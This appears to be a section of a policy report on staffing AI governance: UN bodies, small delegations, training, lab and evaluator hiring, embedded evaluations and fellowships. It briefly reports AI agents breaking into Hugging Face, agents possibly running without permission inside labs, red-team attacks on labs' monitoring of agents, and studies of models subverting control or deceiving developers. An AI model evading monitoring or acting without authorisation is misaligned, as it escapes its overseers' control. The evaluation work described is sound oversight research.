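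Under Article 69, national authorities can also call on the AI Office's Scientific Panel of 60 experts, although they may have to pay a fee. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November 2026 the panel had a chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and a vice-chair, Nicolas Moës. A small country that investigates one difficult case a year could benefit greatly, but the panel could not support every country at once. If each of the 27 member states asked for two experts in the same month, only six would be left for the AI Office.

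Neither arrangement replaces local staff. An inspector who investigates hiring software in Denmark has to read Danish job advertisements, know Danish employment law and talk to Danish employers. Good standards would make this work easier, because the inspector could check a system against detailed requirements instead of deciding what the Act means by an acceptable risk. Each national authority will need more expertise of its own the later the standards arrive.

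## The United Nations and countries with few AI specialists

A small EU country with a difficult case can ask the AI Office's panel of experts for help. Most governments elsewhere have no such panel, and AI has quickly become a diplomatic issue for them. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, while five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier.

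In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies to give governments shared evidence and a place to discuss it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who report each year on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society that lasts up to two days. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), restricts both to non-military AI, and neither has any regulatory power.

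### What the two bodies have done

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Its members finished a preliminary report in three months (Xinhua, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, 2026), in time for the first Dialogue that July. They have since begun to publish shorter briefs, including one in September that described how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier.

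Briefs like this are most useful to governments without evaluators of their own. But the panel summarises existing research rather than testing models, so its reports depend largely on what the labs and a few national testing bodies publish.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after months of consultations. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released an 18-page summary in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The co-chairs saw growing agreement on protecting children and on building countries' "capacity, not access alone", in the words of the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Governments still disagreed about what AI governance should cover and which institutions should be responsible for it.

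The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These understandings will feed into a wider UN review in September 2027, when the General Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

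### Borrowed staff and unpaid members

The General Assembly gave the two bodies no budget of their own. It asked the secretary-general to support them "within existing resources", and invited governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. Some of that money may pay for people from developing countries to travel to meetings. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the UN's digital technology office coordinates the panel's secretariat, which includes staff from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO.

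Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, describes how this arrangement came about in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. UN bodies were competing for shrinking donor money and lobbying governments to strengthen their own mandates. Member states did not want to hand the secretariat to the digital office alone, so they called on expertise from across the UN. The digital office still ended up in charge of coordination, with help from the other bodies.

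The clearest constraint on the panel is therefore a shortage of funded posts. The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting at which diplomats and experts discussed the panel's prospects. One lesson from older scientific panels was that such panels need a small core team of writers with real authority. The AI panel's members are unpaid and nearly all have other work. If each gave one day a week to the preliminary report for three months, they contributed about 520 days in total, a little over two years' work for one full-time employee.

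Political support is uneven too. The United States insisted on a recorded vote when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. In September the White House's Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Without American support, it would be harder to make borrowed staff permanent.

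### Sixty-five applicants for every seat

Recruiting the panel itself was easy. The UN accepted applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, about 65 for each seat. According to António Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the applications. Guterres then recommended 40 people, whom the General Assembly appointed for three years from 12 February 2026.

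Guterres had to weigh expertise, range of disciplines, gender and geography, and could choose no more than two people with the same nationality or employer. He chose 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regions, nearly half of them from developing regions. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda among their nationalities. Africans therefore hold at least a tenth of the seats, although only about 2% of AI research comes from Africa.

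Experts do not always work in their country of nationality. The United Nations' *Panel Members* shows that the Latvian member, Aleksandra Korolova, works at Princeton and the Finnish member, Anna Korhonen, at Cambridge. Their appointments do not give the Latvian and Finnish governments anyone new to consult from day to day.

The 2,600 applications do not show that full-time experts are plentiful. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* required a form and a CV of up to three pages. A professor could join without resigning, moving or taking a pay cut, and would gain prestige. Bengio is a professor in Montreal, helps to run a nonprofit, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the AI Office's panel. One person can hold several part-time seats like these, but could not work full time for both the UN and the AI Office.

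The call was also broad, covering agriculture, health, robotics and disinformation as well as AI safety and international law. An expert in using AI to detect crop disease might be an excellent panel member but unable to check a lab's claims about cyberattacks. The total also includes everyone who sent in the form, however poorly qualified. A better test of supply would be to advertise 40 permanent posts in Geneva at normal UN salaries and count the suitable people who accepted.

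The applications make it hard to argue that whole regions have no experts. They are weak evidence of how many experts each country has, because a country needed only one applicant to be among the 140.

### Counting who takes part

The best-known figure on unequal participation comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of the UN's temporary advisory body on AI. The body examined seven leading initiatives from outside the UN and found that seven countries were parties to all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were parties to none. The UN AI panel's July 2026 report still used the figure of 118, according to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026).

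The figure partly reflects which countries were invited, although it is often taken to show a lack of expertise. One of the seven initiatives was a statement by ministers of the G7 countries, so at most seven countries could have joined all of them. The advisory body also left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, which were open to far more countries.

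Invitations also mattered in the Council of Europe's negotiations on an AI treaty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that eleven states from outside the organisation took part, five of them Latin American and none African. None came from South or Southeast Asia either. A training course in Nairobi would not have given Kenya a place in the negotiations without an invitation.

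*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 40 countries, in which only six had signed all five of the main international declarations and initiatives on AI safety. The survey doesn't really update the earlier count of 118, since it covers fewer countries and applies a stricter test. Governments also decline to sign for political reasons, as the United States and Britain did at the Paris summit in 2025.

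Attendance at the Dialogue is more encouraging. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes all 193 UN members sitting at the same table, but this is probably true only in the sense that all of them could attend. If the 163 were all UN members, 30 members sent no delegation, and at least 88 of the 118 countries in the older count were there. The Dialogue has widened access to the discussion, though attending a two-day meeting is much easier than influencing a text.

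### One diplomat, several meetings

*Diplomacy in the AI Era* (Foloppe, 2025), a master's thesis that draws on interviews with diplomats in Geneva, defines a small delegation as a permanent mission of five or fewer diplomats. The Central African Republic's mission has four. Diplomats in missions this small each cover several subjects, so they rarely know any of them in depth. They also have less time to read long UN reports, which often appear late. Draft resolutions are often available only in English. Larger missions can send a specialist to each technical meeting, and their diplomats can take turns when negotiations run into the night.

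The first Dialogue had four thematic discussions, with up to two running at once, according to a United Nations transcript. If they all ran in pairs, a country with one AI specialist could follow only half of them. The ITU's AI summit took place back-to-back with the Dialogue, so the same person might have had a full week of meetings to cover.

The Dialogue also alternates between Geneva and New York, where most countries have separate missions. A diplomat who learned the subject in Geneva in 2026 may have no part in the 2027 talks in New York, and a colleague there will have to learn it from the beginning.

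Meetings outside the UN add to the work. The South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) argues that the growing number of high-level AI events has pushed many developing countries' priorities aside. In 2027 governments will have to prepare for the New York Dialogue, an AI summit in Geneva and the September review. A small mission would probably gain more from preparing well for one meeting than from reading out a general statement at three.

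Countries can share scarce expertise by negotiating as a bloc. Oweke's bloc let 134 countries use the same negotiators. But each country has to accept a common position, even when its own interests differ.

A bloc with capable negotiators can still fail to get what it wants. When governments were designing the panel, developing countries wanted more say in nominating its experts and a limited role in guiding its administration. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence, and the final resolution gives governments' nominations only "due consideration". More technical experts would not have settled this dispute. Developing countries did secure a rule on geographical balance, and independence from governments is probably good for the panel's science.

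Expertise matters more when a government has to judge someone else's advice. According to Oweke, some UN bodies gave governments self-serving interpretations of the rules. An experienced legal adviser may be more likely to notice this than a diplomat who also covers health and trade. The same problem arises when a large delegation proposes wording and explains its technical consequences, because a small delegation may have only an evening to decide whether the explanation is right.

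Companies are another source of advice, and they were among the more than 1,000 outside organisations that attended the Geneva Dialogue. Four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, so Oweke questions the panel's independence from industry. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that participants at a meeting right after the Dialogue wanted to know more about who shapes the Dialogue's agenda. None of this shows that companies write small countries' negotiating positions.

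Foloppe concludes that AI could help small delegations prepare and take part, provided that diplomats learn to use it and their data stays secure. A model can summarise 200 pages of amendments in minutes. But larger delegations can use the same tools and have more money to adapt them. A small mission would also be relying on a company's product for advice on rules that apply to that company, and would still need someone who could spot a bad answer.

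Cheaper measures would help sooner. Governments have asked for predictable timetables and for hybrid meetings, which let specialists in the capital take part without flying. The Global Network Initiative's *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?* advises countries in the global South to agree common positions before May 2027. Four neighbouring countries with one specialist each could cover every session of the Dialogue by dividing its four themes between them and sharing their notes.

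### Training for officials

One of the larger training efforts comes from China. Around 40 states, mainly from the global South, have attended workshops linked to China's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A related group on building AI capacity has attracted representatives of about 100 states. China has not officially published a complete list of the countries that attended the workshops. A count of states does not show how many officials attended, what they learned or whether they still work on AI.

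The workshops may still be valuable to a ministry with no other offer. They also have a political purpose. Under the Chinese initiative, only states would participate in international cooperation on AI, whereas the UN Dialogue includes companies and civil society. An official trained by only one side might take its view of who should participate for granted, as might an official trained only by an American company.

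African researchers are developing a more local source of expertise. Research ICT Africa's *A networked approach to capacity building* (2025) describes a meeting at which think tanks and policy researchers from across the continent discussed plans with the UN's digital office. Amandeep Gill, who heads that office, wanted them to share resources, evidence and standards for measuring results. A network like this will not quickly produce a negotiator for every government, but its members can advise officials year after year, and a ministry can call a researcher in Cape Town without paying a full-time salary.

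The UN may add a third route. On 1 July 2026, Guterres promised to set out proposals "soon" to help countries build the capacity to deal with AI, according to a UN transcript. The most useful proposals would probably pay for posts as well as courses. Fellowships in London and Washington can train some officials, but a mission with four diplomats loses a quarter of them if one leaves for a year.

Rotation makes all such training expensive to maintain. Suppose a programme trained two officials from each of the 118 countries in the 2024 count, and each official moved to a different subject after three years. It would have to train 236 people at first and then about 79 a year to replace those who left. Training local researchers or permanent civil servants alongside diplomats would reduce the yearly number, because they tend to change subject less often than diplomats do.

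Countries also need different kinds of training. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, objects to treating the global South as a single group and puts Pacific and Caribbean island states in a separate category. Brazil and India have many engineers, so they may gain most from teaching some of those engineers about treaties. An island state with a few dozen diplomats might do better to share a permanent AI adviser with its neighbours.

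### People who understand China

Governments also need people who understand both Chinese and Western AI policy. Advanced chips and models come mainly from the United States and China. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the difficult choice other countries face between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. To choose well, a government has to understand the models, the companies behind them and the laws those companies must obey.

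The choice is becoming diplomatic as well as technical. China's AI cooperation organisation has 38 members, while 35 states have signed an American statement on AI opportunity. The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reports that the State Department drafted a letter warning those signatories that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The letter was undated and unsent at the time, so it is weak evidence of a firm American demand. A government would still want someone who can judge how serious the pressure from each side is.

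Such knowledge matters when interpreting wording. China's 2023 initiative asked states to respect other countries' "national sovereignty" when supplying AI abroad, and The Next Web finds that the phrase now carries more weight because China has an organisation to promote it. A newcomer would take it for routine diplomatic language, but someone who has followed Chinese policy would recognise its origin and ask what it would mean for, say, an outside inspection of a data centre.

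A specialist needs to read Chinese, know which ministries and companies matter, and understand enough about AI to tell a real safety measure from a slogan. There is no census of such people, but these skills take years to learn, so supply probably cannot rise quickly. Security rules may also make specialists harder to employ. For example, Britain's residence rules for vetting could keep an analyst who recently spent three years in Beijing out of a job that needs that experience.

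The United States and China also reached a narrow deal on AI incidents in 2026. If an AI agent causes damage in both countries, officials will have to work out quickly what happened and whether the other side's account is credible. Good translators will help, but they cannot judge a technical explanation.

### How the nuclear agency trains inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long dealt with a similar shortage. It recruits inspectors from many countries, including some with little nuclear industry, to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. New inspectors take a course of several months in which they learn the law, practise measuring nuclear material and carry out exercises at real facilities. The agency also runs a traineeship of about ten months for graduates and junior professionals from developing countries. Some former trainees become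 inspectors, and others work for nuclear authorities at home.

The agency's experience shows that a country does not need its own reactors to produce a competent inspector. An international employer can teach the specialised part of the job to people with a good general scientific education, then give them regular work and experienced colleagues. Similar training could probably prepare a physicist from Ghana or an engineer from Bolivia to run established tests on AI models.

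Nuclear inspectors have much more stable work than AI inspectors would. They can weigh, sample and seal uranium and plutonium, and these methods remain useful for decades. Anyone with access to a model's weights, however, can copy them in minutes, and even a new test can quickly become too easy, as AISI found with Zero Energy. An AI inspector would need retraining almost continuously, preferably by people who had recently worked with the newest models, most of whom work for the labs.

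The legal difference is larger still. Countries have signed agreements that require them to declare their nuclear material and admit IAEA inspectors. No treaty gives the UN's AI panel a right to enter a data centre or examine a model, and the panel's mandate is only to assess research. The IAEA can also offer its trainees a realistic chance of a paid job as an inspector, which no UN body can yet do for AI.

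## Competition for staff from AI labs and independent evaluators

AI labs and independent evaluators recruit from the same small field as AISI and the AI Office, and they can offer specialists paid jobs that the UN cannot. Some of their work also serves the public, so a specialist who turns down a government job may still contribute to AI governance.

### Governance jobs in the labs

According to METR's *Updates*, at least eight companies, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, had published safety frameworks by February 2025. In a safety framework, a company states which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Governance specialists help write the frameworks and apply them to new models. Other specialists work on compliance with laws such as the AI Act, represent the company in talks with governments, or research policies it might support.

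Some labs also publish risk reports assessing the dangers of their own models. Anthropic's August 2026 report has a section on the risks of automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models as of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Writers of these reports must understand the research well enough to answer such criticism.

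New laws create AI governance work at companies as well as at regulators. When the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, the recipients needed people to find the documents, check the technical claims and decide what the law required. If each of the 27 companies that had signed the Code of Practice by September 2025 hired two more compliance specialists, together they would hire 54 people. The AI Office, which hopes to add about 40 people in 2027, would compete with them for some of the best candidates.

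### Pay

The large pay packages in news stories about AI go mostly to leading researchers and engineers, so they are a poor guide to what a lab pays a lawyer or policy analyst. Technical staff at the top companies can easily earn more than five times AISI's highest salary, including its special allowance.

The pay gap is probably smaller for policy staff, because labs can also recruit them from law firms, consultancies and government. A moderate pay rise might therefore be enough to keep a lawyer at the AI Office, but no ordinary civil service salary could match a lab's offer to a leading researcher.

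Governments also have to compete with nonprofits. METR advertises "base salaries competitive with top AI labs" in *Careers*, although labs can also offer shares. An engineer can therefore work in the public interest without accepting a government salary. METR also pays candidates for work tests and for a trial of about two days.

METR can afford this because donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026, roughly seven times the American testing centre's regular annual budget. The $71 million would pay for about 156 person-years of specialist work at the centre, based on IFP's estimate of its cost per specialist, including computing and overheads. It would pay for fewer at METR's salaries, and the donors may spread the money over several years.

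### How many people outside evaluation needs

Outside evaluators used to focus on testing finished models shortly before release. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine METR assessments of particular models in 2025, but only two in the first nine months of 2026, as METR moved towards assessing whole companies. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined internal models and private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started running without permission, but could not have hidden a large operation from an active investigation.

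Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for this change. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, points out that tests of a final model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warning signs, which an evaluator can learn little about by testing a finished model from outside.

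Evaluations inside a lab take more staff time than most earlier tests, but they still involve few people. METR and Apollo have described several recent projects in enough detail to compare them. In one, a METR employee worked with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the staffing of METR's longest project at Anthropic, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) does the same for Apollo's work at OpenAI.

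| Project | Staff | Length | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's attacks on Anthropic's monitoring of its agents | 1 | 3 weeks | 3 |
| METR and Redwood's attacks on OpenAI's monitoring | 2 | 3 weeks | 6 |
| METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | 2.5 full-time equivalents | 11 weeks | About 28 |
| Apollo's study of whether OpenAI's models subvert control | 6 | 4 months | About 104, if all work full time |

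METR's 11-week study took about half a year of one person's time. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. More staff might have narrowed that range, but both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

Permanent teams would be harder to staff. Keeping a team of six at each of five labs would require 30 people, probably about as many as the American testing centre employs in total. METR lists 27 technical staff on its website, so keeping six at one company would take more than a fifth of them. Evaluators also need security staff. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

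Demand for evaluators will probably grow because the companies in a recent White House accord promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic is also using SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned in October that evaluators need expertise suited to the system being tested (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Someone who tests only the model may miss what it can do with the software around it.

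### The terms of access

The six METR employees at Anthropic have company equipment, workspace and much the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what counts as sensitive. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered, but outsiders cannot check much of its reasoning.

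OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. On 16 November, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four assessors as METR, Apollo, Transluce (which studies the behaviour of AI systems) and Goodfire (which studies how models work internally). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

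The arrangement seems to fall short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and considers their projects valuable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

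Restrictions like these take up the time of scarce experts. An evaluator who hears about a fault over lunch may need days to prove it from the records. Giving the same six people wider access might produce more useful findings than adding two colleagues.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the most sceptical response to the Anthropic arrangement, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and close social ties to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Experts with no friends at the labs are hard to find because the field is so small.

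Gyges is right about authority, but an unqualified "no" is too strong. METR publicly questioned Anthropic's judgement about the early warning threshold and told readers how much evidence was missing. It accepts free computing credits from AI companies but no money, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier labs. These safeguards make METR's findings more credible than a company's own report, though they do not make it a regulator.

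Goodfire's role is less independent. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the project looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. If a lab bought an evaluator, the public could lose a whole team of outside experts at once.

### Do evaluators take staff from governments?

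Independent evaluators and government institutes do some of the same work. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed the American and British institutes alongside METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs as outside testers of its o3 model. METR's recruits in 2026 included researchers from top PhD programmes, whom AISI would presumably also like to hire. Competition is therefore likely, but it is unclear how many of these recruits had a government offer or would have accepted one.

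Governments also benefit from METR's staff, and one engineer there may help both the UK and the EU at the same time. AISI helps fund METR, and the AI Office pays it for technical help in assessing the risk of losing control of AI. This contract gives the AI Office access to American experts whom its citizenship rule would prevent it from employing. At least one government unit also uses the software METR has released for running large evaluations.

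The AI Office still needs staff who can judge METR's advice and act on it. METR's knowledge depends partly on access that the labs can withdraw. If the AI Office relied on METR instead of training its own evaluators, it would depend indirectly on the companies it supervises.

Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them. Public money would make evaluators less dependent on donors. It could also help them outbid governments for staff, unless some of it went to public bodies as well.

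### Moves between labs and governments

Geoffrey Irving at AISI, Simon Möller at the AI Office and Collin Burns, who spent less than a week at the American testing centre, all brought knowledge of AI companies into government. People who have trained models at a lab are especially valuable to AISI because the companies do not tell it how they train their models.

People also move from government to AI labs. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American centre, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who set up AISI as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. Former officials can help a lab understand what a regulator needs, but an official who hopes for a job at a lab may be reluctant to criticise it. The public body also loses experience it may have spent years building. These prominent cases do not show whether governments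 gain or lose more people overall.

Cooling-off rules mainly limit former officials' influence on government. Britain normally bars former ministers from lobbying the government for two years. Senior EU officials usually may not lobby their former institution for 12 months, and many senior US officials may not contact their old agency on someone else's behalf for a year. All of them can usually still take a job outside government, so the rules do little to keep expertise in government.

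Temporarily banning former AISI staff from joining labs would protect the public better but could make recruitment harder. Someone who spent two years at AISI and then had to wait a year before joining a lab would give up three years of industry pay. A narrower rule, such as keeping new recruits away from decisions about their former employer, would probably deter fewer people. OpenAI's terms for its outside assessors also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

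Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 and now works at METR, an independent evaluator. Benton's main reason, given in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), was that outsiders cannot see what is happening at the frontier, so political support for slowing down is unlikely to develop. A former employee knows where to look for problems at Anthropic but may also have friends or shares there. Anthropic's own criteria rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company.

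### Whether safety-minded staff should leave the labs

Benton's move came just before a public argument about where people who worry about AI should work. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Key colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026).

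The next month Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's AI panel, appealed to lab researchers in an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Bengio argues that the labs' safety work is not slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that American companies must win the race because otherwise China will, and he rejects each company's belief that only it would use the technology morally. He also does not expect sufficient regulation to arrive in time.

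Bengio's alternative is LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal to build AI that follows human safety instructions and does not scheme. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it that month. He also describes his own past as a warning, because he loved his research and for years believed what he needed to believe to continue it.

Bengio accepts that there are real reasons to stay at a lab, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public. Benton reports that former colleagues also fear less conscientious people would replace them. How much this fear matters depends on how scarce safety researchers are. If they are plentiful, a lab can soon replace a researcher's skills, though perhaps not their willingness to object. If they are scarce, the lab may do weaker safety work for months on models it will release anyway, but the researcher who leaves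 will also be more valuable to an evaluator or a government.

Outside evaluators also need cooperative people inside the lab. METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff for its 11-week study, and a lab whose most cautious employees had all left would probably be harder to assess. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, an interview by Rob Wiblin, covers critics' objection that Bengio's alternative may arrive too late to matter because the leading labs are advancing so fast.

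The case for staying at a lab is strongest for people who can delay a release or change how the lab trains a model. It is weaker for those who mainly run tests or write about policy, since they could do similar work for an evaluator with more freedom to criticise. Coxon described "almost resignation" at the labs, where people accept the race and try to make their own work as safe as possible. People in that position have reason to ask what they have changed in the past year, because the hope of future influence can justify staying indefinitely.

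Even if many people followed Bengio's advice, governments might gain few of them. LawZero also competes for technical researchers, and METR had plenty of new funding. None of the six teams at the US government's testing centre was hiring that October.

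## Fellowships that train newcomers

Labs, evaluators and governments would compete less for the same specialists if more people could do the work. Many newcomers learn it through a fellowship, a fixed-term, usually paid programme that trains people in a field or places them with an employer. Nonprofits run the best-known fellowships in AI governance, largely with philanthropic money.

### How a fellowship works

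Most newcomers can start with an introductory course, which is easier to get into than a fellowship. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a 2026 essay, draws on rejection letters from more than 20 organisations. Almost half of the letters mention BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI governance and technical safety. Many letters also advise people to publish something, because a course certificate does not show whether someone can produce useful work. A fellowship gives newcomers a few months and a supervisor to produce something they can publish.

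GovAI, a think tank with offices in London and Washington, runs one of the most selective governance fellowships. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* describes the London version. Applicants apply in writing, and those who pass the first check take an automated abstract reasoning test of about 20 minutes. GovAI then pays the remaining candidates to do a work test from home, interviews the best of them and contacts their references.

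Each fellow gets a supervisor from GovAI's staff or wider network. Fellows explore the field for two weeks, then settle on a research question with the supervisor's help. They spend most of the next ten weeks on a report, article or similar work. They also attend weekly seminars, question outside experts and comment on one another's drafts. GovAI pays them £12,000 for the three months.

GovAI's winter fellowship lasts only 12 weeks, from 18 January to 9 April 2027, but the application deadline for at least one track was 12 July 2026. Someone who applied in July will therefore finish about nine months later, and may still have to find a job.

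Employers need more than researchers. In summer 2026 GovAI tried out an Applied Track for people with experience in areas such as communications, operations or fundraising, and it has repeated it for winter. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, the people most in demand include operations staff, research managers and those who work directly with policymakers. GovAI also offers American policy professionals a free course that takes five hours a week.

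The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, usually has its fellows join work that a supervisor is already doing. In IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, all fellows spend two weeks in Washington, then ten more either there, in London or at home. Some write a research paper, while others organise workshops, help assess grant applications or draft policy memos. A fellow who joins an existing project has less freedom than one at GovAI but probably sees more of what the job is like.

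Two people supervise each fellow in the ERA fellowship in Cambridge. According to ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an outside expert discusses the research with the fellow for an hour a week, and a research manager on ERA's staff keeps the project on schedule. ERA plans to take 30 to 35 fellows in winter 2027 across three streams. One stream covers technical governance, such as how a regulator could check a company's claims about its computing power. Some fellows in that stream may later be able to do the evaluation work that AISI and the AI Office struggle to recruit for.

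Talos Network prepares people for policy jobs in Europe. Its spring 2026 fellows took an eight-week online course and spent a week in Brussels meeting people who work in the field. Many then take a paid placement of four to six months, usually at a think tank. Talos funds the placements, according to *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* (2025) by CFG, one of the host think tanks. Talos strongly prefers EU citizens, which is sensible given the nationality rules at the AI Office and other EU institutions.

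Pay and eligibility vary, and GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* has stricter rules than the London programme.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Who can join |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, London | 12 weeks | £12,000 | Any nationality, with visa sponsorship |
| GovAI, Washington | 12 weeks | $21,000 | People who can already work in the US |
| IAPS | 12 weeks | $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows | People in many countries, but no work visas |
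| ERA, Cambridge | 10 weeks | £10,000 | Any nationality, with visa sponsorship |
| Talos | 9 weeks, then a placement of 4–6 months | Paid placement | Mainly EU citizens |

A policy researcher from Nairobi could train in London or Cambridge, or join IAPS from home, but would need an American work permit to take GovAI's Washington fellowship.

Fellowships also help employers judge candidates. In interviews with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, the most trusted evidence about a candidate was a recommendation from a respected colleague who had worked with them. A newcomer who does well in a fellowship leaves with such a recommendation. Some employers thought three months was too short to tell whether someone could work independently. Longer stays may help. More than half of the last IAPS cohort extended their fellowships by 4 to 12 weeks, and ERA offers its best fellows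 funded posts of six months or more.

### Counting applications

GovAI's *Talent Program Manager*, a job advertisement from September 2026, says that the fellowship takes 60 to 70 people twice a year and accepts about 0.5% of applicants. With 65 places per cohort, that implies about 13,000 applications for each cohort, or 26,000 a year. Because the cohort size varies and the percentage is rounded, the number per cohort could be anywhere from about 11,000 to 16,000.

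Earlier figures make this estimate plausible. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 18,000 applications in 2025, up from 9,700 in 2024. Reaching 26,000 in 2026 would require a 44% rise, which is smaller than the previous year's. GovAI had 81 fellows in 2025 (74 according to the director's introduction), so it accepted roughly 0.45% of applications. The number of fellows more than doubled from 2024, so the acceptance rate rose slightly even though applications nearly doubled.

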